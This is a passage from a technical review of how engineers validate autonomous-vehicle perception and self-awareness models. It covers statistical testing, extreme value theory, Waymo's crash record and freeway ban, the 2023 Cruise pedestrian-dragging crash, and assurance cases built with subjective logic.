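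A useful measurement would show how many errors the car avoids by acting on low confidence. For example, suppose a model interprets 1,000 scenes and gets 50 wrong, and the car slows down and ignores the interpretation in the 100 scenes with the lowest confidence. If 40 of the errors are in those 100 scenes, the error rate in the other 900 falls from 5% to 1.1%. If confidence is unrelated to the errors, only about five of them will be in those 100 scenes, and the car will slow down 100 times without lowering the error rate in the rest. Engineers would have to repeat the measurement with different wordings and in different weather, since an average could hide a condition in which the model is confident and wrong.

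Li and colleagues also distinguish passive monitoring, such as a car subsystem that reports errors, from reflection that changes what the system does. In dynamic risk management, the interpreting model doesn't have to do both. It can supply a confidence estimate, and a separate rule can use that estimate to lower the speed. Engineers can prove that the rule works, but they still need measurements to show that the confidence estimates are reliable enough for the rule to use.

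### Rare events and real sensors

The simulated car in *ReSonAte* crashed so often that 608 runs were enough to compare estimates with outcomes. That would be too few runs for a car that rarely crashes. If such a car completed all 608 one-minute runs without a collision, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it crashes less often than about once every 3.4 hours. They would need 300,000 hours without a collision, or 18 million runs, to show with the same confidence that it crashes less than once every 100,000 hours.

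The probability estimates have the same limit. After 300 runs, the lowest failure probability that Laplace's rule can give is 1 in 302. A barrier that fails once in a million times would therefore appear more than 3,000 times as likely to fail as it is. Conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration cases to give a finite range that misses the true value at most once in a million times.

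Engineers can use simulations more efficiently by concentrating on dangerous conditions, which *ReSonAte* describes as future work. If 1,000 simulated sensor faults lead to 20 collisions, and the fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, it causes about one collision in 50,000 hours. The simulations show only how often the fault leads to a collision, so engineers must get the frequency of the fault from another source. If it is once in 100 hours instead, the risk is ten times as high.

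Simulated traffic is another source of error. Some simulators replay recordings, so other road users can't react to the car under test. If the car brakes for a false alarm, the vehicle behind drives into it, although a real driver might have stopped. Other simulators use programs that react, but then the result depends on how realistically those programs imitate people.

A simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody put into it, so more runs won't reveal a variable that is missing from both the simulator and the risk model. Simulated hazards may also differ from real ones. The blocked-camera detector in *ReSonAte* raises an alarm when connected black pixels cover more than 15% of the image. *ReSonAte* tested it by covering 15% to 30% of the image with black pixels, which closely matched the detector's definition of a blockage. Mud on a real lens may be brown, out of focus and thin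 enough to let some light through. The traffic-sign study came closer to real conditions because it started from real photographs, but it added the rain and dirt digitally. Rain added to a finished photograph doesn't affect the camera's exposure or leave drops on the glass that bend the light from oncoming headlights.

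## Evidence from vehicles and vessels in operation

Vehicles in service encounter real rain and mud, and hazards that nobody thought to simulate, so their operating record is the most direct evidence of how safe they are. But because serious accidents are rare, measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of driving.

### How far a vehicle must drive

Suppose collisions happen independently of each other at a constant rate of *p* per kilometre. The probability that a car drives *n* kilometres without a collision is then e^(−*pn*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, engineers need a distance so long that a car with a rate of *p* or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a collision:

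e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for the distance, −ln(α) / *p*, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that isn't safe enough. It starts from an example in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. The example uses a confidence of only 67%, which shortens the distance to about 1.1 / *p*.

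If the target is at most one collision in 3.85 million km, the car has to drive 3 × 3.85 = 11.55 million km without one. A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 300 km a day, would need 385 days.

Even a car twice as safe as the target would probably fail this test. It would have 1.5 collisions on average over that distance, so its chance of having none is only 22%. Engineers can permit one collision, but this raises the distance to about 18.3 million km, and they have to choose the rule before they start. Extending a failed test until the results look better gives an unsafe car extra chances to pass by luck.

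Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, based on RAND's figures of nearly 3 trillion miles driven by Americans each year and 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013. A fleet would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing could take decades or hundreds of millions of miles to cover the full range of situations.

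As with other tests, the result applies only to the software and the mix of conditions in the test.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so engineers have tried to use them to estimate the collision rate. They apply extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Engineers first need a measure of how close each event came to a collision. One such measure is the brake threat number, the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the highest deceleration it can achieve. At 1 or more, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Engineers choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and record by how much each event exceeds it. If the threshold is high enough, then under fairly general conditions the excess *y* approximately follows

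*P*(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly the probability falls for large values. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

Suppose a car drives 100,000 km and records 100 events above 0.5, and σ is 0.05. A collision requires an excess of 0.5.

| ξ | Chance that an event becomes a collision | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045% | One in 22 million km |
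| 0.1 | 0.098% | One in 1.0 million km |

The car drove less than a hundredth of the 11.55 million km that the direct test requires. The car meets the target of one collision in 3.85 million km, however, only if ξ is close to zero. With 100 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily fit either row of the table.

Researchers have tested the method on data from real driving. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) used a 250,000 km field test to examine how precise its estimates are. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold using several criteria and calculated confidence intervals for the mean time between failures. In *Real-time risk estimation for active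 road safety* (2024), a model fitted to data from Waymo's sensors did less well, predicting too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Overestimating severe events is safer than underestimating them, but engineers extrapolate from the severe end of the curve.

The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses, with the same causes, which is doubtful for failures of awareness. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the software calculates no threat number for that person, and the car may hit them without first recording a near miss. An error in the self-awareness model can also distort the threat number. If a car needs to brake at 5 m/s² and its model puts its maximum braking at 8 m/s², the threat number is 0.63. If the road is wet and the real maximum is 4 m/s², the number should be 1.25. Engineers therefore need a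 separate record of what happened, for example from a second set of sensors or from people who review the video.

### Testing redundant channels separately

Redundant design can also reduce the distance. Suppose a car has two perception channels and reacts if either detects an obstacle. If their errors are independent, both channels will rarely miss the same obstacle, so engineers can test each channel against a much weaker target.

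Suppose a car meets one obstacle per kilometre and that missing it always leads to a collision. To have at most one collision in 3.85 million km, each channel may miss one obstacle in 1,962, because 1,962² is about 3.85 million. By the 3 / *p* rule, each channel then needs a test of only about 5,900 km without a miss, which is about 1/2,000 of 11.55 million km. However, the confidence that both channels meet their targets is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

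The result depends almost entirely on the two channels missing obstacles independently. If one miss in 100 comes from a cause that affects both channels, such as heavy rain, the car misses an obstacle about once in 187,000 km, 20 times as often as permitted. A test of 5,900 km has only about a 3% chance of including such a shared miss. Showing directly that shared misses are rare enough would take millions of kilometres with both channels running, which is the test engineers wanted to avoid, so they need an argument from the design instead.

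*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) finds that using independent subsystems greatly reduces the amount of test data needed, while using correlated ones reduces it less. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model that accounts for dependent sensor errors, but engineers still have to know how strong the dependence is. They add that a fully independent second channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for a system as complex as automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle also brakes for both channels' false alarms.

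Betschinske and colleagues examine these and other ways to shorten road testing and conclude that each has substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road tests.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough for a direct comparison with people. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

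| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The total corresponds to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, a difference far too large to be chance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. The percentages for individual cities depend heavily on the crash rate of local human drivers. Waymo's rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly similar, but the human rate is almost three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

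The human figures come from police reports, so Waymo adjusts them for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, so the result doesn't depend on it. Waymo also weights the human rate by the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because data on when people drive are lacking.

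Similar evidence comes from an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower roads may therefore explain some of the difference in severity.

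Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on city streets than average human drivers would have. They are weaker evidence about the current software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that the cars and their software keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road.

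### Construction zones on the freeway

The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the comparison does not show how safe its cars are on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

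On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Sataua reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets after the ban.

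Waymo's vehicles had previously had trouble in other unusual contexts. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

The November freeway closure incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it is not included in the count of injury crashes. A car can drive past construction workers in a closed lane many times before it hits a worker, and none of those earlier passes will appear in its crash record.

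Even crashes in a rare context would hardly affect the total. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, and that an injury crash is 100 times as likely there as elsewhere. In 271.3 million miles, the cars would drive about 27,000 miles through closures and have about two injury crashes there. This would raise the total from 182 to 184, but chance alone typically changes it by 13 or more in either direction. An awareness model could therefore be dangerously bad at recognising closures without visibly affecting the overall crash rate.

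To assess that model, engineers have to count closures instead of miles. By the 3 / *p* rule, a car must encounter 3,000 closures without entering any to show that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. If it meets one closure in 10,000 miles, the test requires 30 million miles of driving. Engineers can avoid much of this driving by staging closures on a test track and measuring separately how often real ones occur, a split that Betschinske and colleagues describe in general terms. But the staged closures have to resemble the real ones, including those with missing signs or misplaced cones.

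The same arithmetic applies to repairs. If a car wrongly enters one road closure in 100 and engineers then change the software, handling the next 50 closures correctly is weak evidence of an improvement, because the old software would have done the same 60% of the time. It would take about 300 correct closures in a row to reduce that figure to 5%. A period without failures after a recall can therefore end with the same failure, as it did for Waymo in November, three months after freeway rides had begun to return.

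The three cars at Burlingame also show why failures may not be independent. The cars presumably ran the same software, so if one failed to recognise a closure, the others were likely to fail too. Three entries at one closure therefore provide less information about the failure rate than three entries at different closures. Shared software also means that one weakness can endanger a whole fleet at once, which rarely happens with human drivers.

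### Risk models at sea

Ingrid Bouwer Utne's group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology works on supervisory risk control, in which a control system uses one or more risk models to plan a vessel's mission or choose its path. In *Risk-aware autonomous systems for safe and intelligent decision making*, Utne (2023) reports that researchers have tested solutions in simulation and in field experiments with real robotic platforms, focusing on marine systems, where conditions are demanding.

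Field experiments test a risk model with real currents and imperfect sensors, which a simulator can only imitate. They're less useful for measuring accident rates, because research vessels spend so little time at sea.

Researchers also have to decide what the model should measure. According to *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Utne, 2025), a useful metric has to cover both instantaneous and long-term risk, include uncertainty and be in a form that the control system can use. For example, an underwater vehicle in open water may be in no immediate danger but lack the battery charge to return. A metric based only on the distance to the nearest obstacle would show a low risk until it was too late to turn back. The metric also has to make the risk clear to the human supervisor.

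### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A single accident can show how an awareness model fails in more detail than a crash rate can. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her for about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published the analysis with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

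The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when a human driver in a Nissan hit her in the next lane and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | State of the Cruise software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Tracks both, predicts that neither will enter the car's path |
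| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | Classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | The car is travelling at 31 km/h | Detects occupied space, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 s | The car stops for less than 0.1 s, then moves off | Starts a manoeuvre to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The wheels turn by different amounts | Enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
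| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest | Has not detected that she is trapped |

The root cause of the dragging was that the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software located an impact from the last known position of the object. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the recorded position was wrong. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane.

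The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved on because of two errors, one in its model of the collision and another in its model of the road.

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. As in the A340 incident, the components could meet their specifications and still produce a dangerous result. The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, which is the worst-case assumption that engineers recommend for uncertain outputs. Its failure to classify the woman correctly therefore did not affect what the car did after the impact. However, it made no worst-case assumption about her location, although its tracking of her had been unreliable for more than a second.

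A simple self-awareness check finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and this mismatch triggered the degraded state. The check overrode the manoeuvre even though it could not identify the cause of the mismatch. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

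Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticises the design of the pull-over manoeuvre. It was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop out of traffic, but moving at all was the greatest risk in this situation. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and remote staff connected only when it was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them check the camera images, in which the pedestrian's legs were visible throughout.

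Whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place is disputed. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. But Exponent also calculates that the car could have avoided contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the car would have needed to start braking.

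Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths had already become consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. The context-awareness model contained the information needed to foresee the danger, but the software did not use it to do so. More accurate tracking before the Nissan's collision would not have fixed this.

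The investigation has weaknesses as evidence. Cruise paid for it and supplied the data, and the published version is heavily redacted. Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems or culture. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. Admissions that hurt Cruise, such as the misclassified impact and the faulty map, are therefore more credible than the conclusion that nobody could have avoided the first collision.

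### From one crash to a failure rate

After the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the car would have remained stationary with the new version. Developers of other driverless cars can add the case of a person under the vehicle to their hazard analysis and test what their software does, however rare the accident was.

How often the software misjudges an impact does matter for estimating risk, but the Cruise case is of little help in estimating that frequency. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined how often Cruise's cars had come into conflict with pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of such conflicts, including five collisions with a pedestrian, three of which involved an injury. Even if engineers knew that the software had misjudged the impact in one of the five collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of misjudged impacts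 would run from 0.5% to 72%.

Published cases are also not a representative sample of failures, because investigators look into crashes that injure people or attract attention. A car that misclassifies an impact but happens to stop in the right place may never appear in a report. To estimate how often an awareness model is wrong, a company has to record harmless errors as well as harmful ones, and count the times the model was right.

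## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

No single kind of evidence can show whether an awareness model is safe enough, so engineers combine proofs, reviews, experiments and operating records in an assurance case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the elements of such a case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in which claims branch into subclaims and evidence supports every claim at the bottom.

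### A case for one claim

In the stopping example, the critical claim is that the vehicle does not treat a wet road as dry. A learned classifier will always make some errors, so the claim must limit how often this happens. Suppose the engineers claim that, within an operational design domain that excludes ice, the vehicle wrongly keeps only the dry-road distance on at most one wet journey in 1,000.

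Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, propose a structure for such cases. A sufficiency claim states that the system is safe when the engineers' assumptions hold, and a resilience claim states that it stays safe when they don't. Applied to the wet road, with some further subclaims, the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence |
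|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Wet" includes every surface on which a sound car can't brake at 8 m/s² | Expert review, braking tests on wetted tracks |
| Assumption | The road sensors are clean and calibrated | Records of sensor faults |
| Sufficiency | With working sensors, the classifier misses at most one wet journey in 1,000 | Tests in each kind of light and rain |
| Resilience | If a sensor fails, the car notices and keeps the wet-road distance | Experiments with deliberate faults |
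| Control logic | The car keeps the shorter distance only while the current output is "dry" | Model checking |
| Operation | The miss rate does not rise after release | Wheel slips recorded while the output is "dry" |

Writing the case down shows how the parts interact. Say that the sensors work on 99% of wet journeys and that the car notices 90% of sensor failures, but otherwise treats the road as dry. The probability that it treats a wet road as dry is then

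0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002.

The total error rate is twice the limit, although the classifier meets its target. About half of the errors come from the 1% of journeys with a faulty sensor, so even a perfect classifier would only just bring the total down to 0.001. If the car detected 99% of the sensor failures, the total would fall to 0.0011.

The sufficiency claim also needs suitable test data. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give an example of an operational design domain with five road conditions (dry, wet, icy, snowy and broken) and separate entries for time of day, fog, sky, rain, reflections and shadows. These entries combine in 960 ways, some of them impossible. Engineers can count how many of the possible combinations, or how many pairs of conditions, appear in the test data. But a combination that appears may still be far too rare. *Uncertainty-Aware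 Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore compares how often road, weather and traffic conditions occur in the test scenarios with how often they occur where the system will operate.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Reviewers look for defeaters because people who collect only supporting evidence tend to find it. Three defeaters for the wet-road case could be:

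| Defeater | What the engineers find | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| After rain, a thin film of water can make a slippery road look dry | The classifier often misses it | The car keeps the wet-road distance for an hour after rain |
| The test recordings show only two kinds of asphalt | The error rate is the same on six others | None needed, because the tests refute the doubt |
| Wheels rarely slip in gentle driving, so most misses leave no record | This is true | None yet, so the operating record supports the case only weakly |

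Only the film of water led to a change in the car. The doubt about the operating record remains, and whoever approves the car must decide whether it is acceptable. Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby helped to develop, makes this decision explicit. As Herd and colleagues describe it, reviewers assess how well the evidence supports the claims, actively search for defeaters, and then consider the risk from any they could not resolve.

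One proposed measure of confidence is the share of defeaters that engineers have eliminated. Herd and Burton point out that eliminating three defeaters out of five gives a score of 3/5, which doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. The score also gives every defeater equal weight. If the engineers added ten trivial defeaters to the wet-road case and eliminated them all, the score would rise from 2/3 to 12/13, but the gap in the operating record would remain as large.

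### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is a way to calculate with confidence that keeps evidence against a claim separate from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),  *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),  *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

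The prior weight *W* determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. An opinion also has a base rate *a*, usually 0.5, which is the probability people would assume without any evidence. The expected probability of the claim is *b* + *a u*.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this to a learned detector for traffic cones, part of a function that recognises construction sites on motorways. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall, the share of real cones it found, was 95.66%. The table compares this result with no test and with an invented test that has almost the same recall.

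| Test result | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 hits, 1 miss | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 2,334 hits, 106 misses | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the true recall is. The curve is wide after 20 observations and narrow after 2,440. Engineers can read a lower confidence bound from the curve and compare that bound with the target, which is more cautious than comparing the measured recall.

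The uncertainty of 0.001 depends only on the number of cones. If all 2,440 had stood on dry roads in daylight, the formula would give the same result. Herd and Heinemann therefore add uncertainty to the opinion to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

### Doubts about the test data

Herd and Burton calculate this extra uncertainty with a rule called trust discounting. If *t* is the belief that the test data are sound, the rule multiplies the belief and disbelief in the result by *t* and adds the amount removed from them to the uncertainty. Doubts about the data therefore reduce the weight of the detector's good results without counting as evidence that the detector is bad.

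In one example, a neural network recognised 470 of 480 images of construction-site signs, a recall of 98%. The recommended assumption is a recall of at most 94%, which allows for the small sample and for errors in the network's confidence scores. Gaps in the dataset would lower this limit further.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to evaluate safety requirements with such measurements. An invented example shows how doubts about the data can reverse the result. Suppose a detector must reach a recall of 98%, and a very large test measures 99.5%. If the belief that the test data are sound is 98.5%, trust discounting lowers the expected recall to

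0.985 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.015 ≈ 0.9876.

This is still above the target, but the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 96%. An engineer who looked only at the measurement would accept a detector that fails under the full calculation.

The expected recall falls by less than one percentage point, but this reflects a large loss of evidence. However many images the engineers test, the uncertainty is at least 0.015, the same as in an ordinary test of about 131 images. Ten thousand more images of the same kind would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty, whereas a check that raised trust in the data from 98.5% to 99.5% would cut it by two thirds.

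The 98.5% is the weak point because, although engineers can measure some properties of a dataset, turning a coverage figure into a degree of trust is a modelling choice. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check empirically how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

### Safety performance indicators

Test data become outdated, so engineers also monitor claims after release. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, introduced the safety performance indicator for this purpose. It is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the assurance case. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false. Leading indicators, such as the number of uncertain classifications, give early warning, while lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, record harm that has already happened.

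Herd and Heinemann use a leading indicator to update confidence in the cone detector while it operates:

1. For each camera frame, the monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number of cones within a set distance. A result of 0.5 or more is a breach.
2. After ten frames, it forms an opinion about the indicator from the frames with and without a breach.
3. It combines this opinion with the existing opinion about the detector, which has the same effect as adding up the observations.
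4. It moves part of the belief in the detector to disbelief. The more breaches there were, the more it moves.

The last step deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian statistics. Suppose that three frames out of ten are breaches. Adding these frames to the 2,440 test results would lower the expected recall only from 95.6% to 95.5%, a barely noticeable change. With the extra penalty, belief in the detector drops at once, from 0.956 to 0.716 if the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the indicator (here 3/12).

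Belief recovers slowly because a window without breaches adds only ten favourable observations to thousands of existing ones. With these numbers, it would take about 11,500 clean frames to return to 0.95, or 19 minutes at ten frames per second. This asymmetry suits safety monitoring because a clean window is weak evidence that the detector works, but several breaches in a row are strong evidence that something is wrong.

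The researchers tried the method in CARLA. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they partly hid one another. Belief in the claim fell together with belief in the indicator and then recovered gradually. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. A drive without breaches increased belief. A short drive at night produced too little evidence, so much of the uncertainty remained.

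These results show that the update behaves as intended, but not that the confidence values are right, because the study did not compare them with the detector's later performance. The indicator is also lenient. A detector that misses four out of ten cones in every frame never causes a breach, so confidence in it would keep rising even though its recall is only 60%. A frame with no cones in range also counts as a success, so an hour on a motorway without cones would raise confidence even though the detector had nothing to detect.

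The simulator also supplied the true positions of the cones. A real car doesn't have these, so its monitor usually can't detect that a cone was missed. An indicator for the wet-road claim could use wheel slips, which don't depend on the camera, but slips are rare, as noted in the unresolved defeater. Herd and Heinemann list accurate data collection and the choice of thresholds as limitations. They also assume that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when the same hidden cones stay in view for several seconds.

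### Living documents or explanations for people

In 2015, Ewen Denney and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software updates the evidence and the confidence in each claim as operating data arrive. Abeywickrama and colleagues have a framework that rewrites part of an assurance case when verification results change. So far they have implemented it only for development, but they propose extending it to operation. Each claim would have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and the framework would reopen the claim for review if confidence fell below it. After a software update, the framework would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence in an order that reflects its cost and its importance for safety.

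The Dagstuhl participants saw good reasons for such automation, since reviewing a safety case by hand is slow and expensive, while developers release new software quickly. Lee and colleagues add that when a system is built on another company's AI model, the supplier may change the model without notice, so the assurance case can describe a version that no longer exists.

But Troubitsyna and colleagues also report that researchers are clearly divided between those who use the argument as a model for computation and those who see a safety case mainly as a way for people to communicate. On the second view, a safety case should help a reader understand why the system is safe enough. Calculations belong in separate analyses, which can be cited as evidence where they help the explanation. A document whose numbers change every few seconds is hard to discuss, and a regulator can't approve it in the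 ordinary sense.

Different readers may need different versions. Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet operators could follow the confidence values live and respond to a fall, for instance by adding human supervision, while regulators would receive periodic summaries and a record of how the operator dealt with each breach. To prevent constant switching, operators could act only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set time, but this delays the response, which matters if the cars are in danger meanwhile. For the wet-road claim, a car can respond at once by keeping the wet-road distance from the first breach until someone has reviewed the claim.

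Automatic updates also work only within the existing argument. Software can lower confidence in the classifier when wheels slip, but it can't add the defeater about thin films of water unless someone has thought of it. Even in a fully dynamic case, people have to keep checking whether the argument is still right.

### Are the confidence figures too precise?

Critics object that a figure such as 0.956 makes a judgement look like a measurement. Herd and colleagues cite Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway's extensive study of methods for calculating confidence. They accept its warning that no formalism can by itself guarantee that the calculated confidence is right, and that engineers need to understand how their choice of evidence affects the result.

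Their own example, which also concerns construction-site signs, shows how much can depend on a hidden choice. The engineers judge the assumptions about the camera and weather to be "very likely true with high confidence", and the method turns these words into a belief of 0.874 and an expected probability of 91%. If the assumptions hold, the network recognises 98% of the signs. Nothing is known about what happens if they fail, so that opinion is completely uncertain and has an expected probability of 50%. Ordinary probability then gives

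0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.936.

The published result of 98% presumes that the assumptions always hold. The combined opinion has an uncertainty of 0.092, and the base rate used in the calculation counts almost all of it in the system's favour. The lower confidence bound, 89.6%, better reflects how little the engineers know. The case also contains no evidence for its resilience claim, which the 98% figure alone does not show.

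Supporters reply that engineers will use numbers anyway, and that a single measured recall hides even more. *CUBICS* supports this with a test of a detector on 24,650 people in photographs of traffic. Treating all of them as one sample gives a recall of 65.3% with an uncertainty of only 0.0001. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people. A separate opinion for that situation has an expected recall of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083, so engineers can see that the detector probably performs badly there and that they have hardly any data.

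The reply is a convincing argument for separate figures, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. When *CUBICS* combines the situations into one overall opinion, the uncertainty is 21 times as large as in the single sample, but still less than 0.002. This uncertainty accounts for the size of the samples and how often each situation occurs, but not whether the engineers chose the right situations. The base rate also visibly affects the result when data are scarce. The test contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, yet the usual base rate of 0.5 gives an expected recall of one third for such trucks.

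Subjective logic is therefore more useful for finding where evidence is thin than for showing that a system has passed. A reviewer can check whether a different base rate, prior weight or degree of trust would change a decision. If cautious but reasonable values would reverse it, the engineers need better evidence.

### What standards and laws require

No current standard prescribes subjective logic or a minimum confidence for awareness models. UL 4600 comes closest to the methods in this section. It requires a safety case in which, according to Herd and Heinemann, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The manufacturer chooses the technology and the thresholds of the indicators.

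ISO 21448 is built around triggering conditions, which expose weaknesses that were always present. A film of water that looks dry is one example. Engineers have to find as many of these conditions as they can, make the known ones safe and show that the remaining unknown ones pose an acceptably low risk. In the wet-road case, the sufficiency claim addresses known conditions and the resilience claim addresses unknown ones. The Dagstuhl participants found the standard ambiguous about how to assess machine learning.

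ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, includes guidance on the assurance argument for an AI system. Its definition of data covers everything used to train, test and validate a model, so poor test recordings are as much a safety problem as poor training images. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. Both are less formal than a full international standard. All four documents are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes them binding.

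In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that gaps remain between the assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional ones. They propose combining several extensions of existing methods, which they expect to narrow the gaps but not close them.

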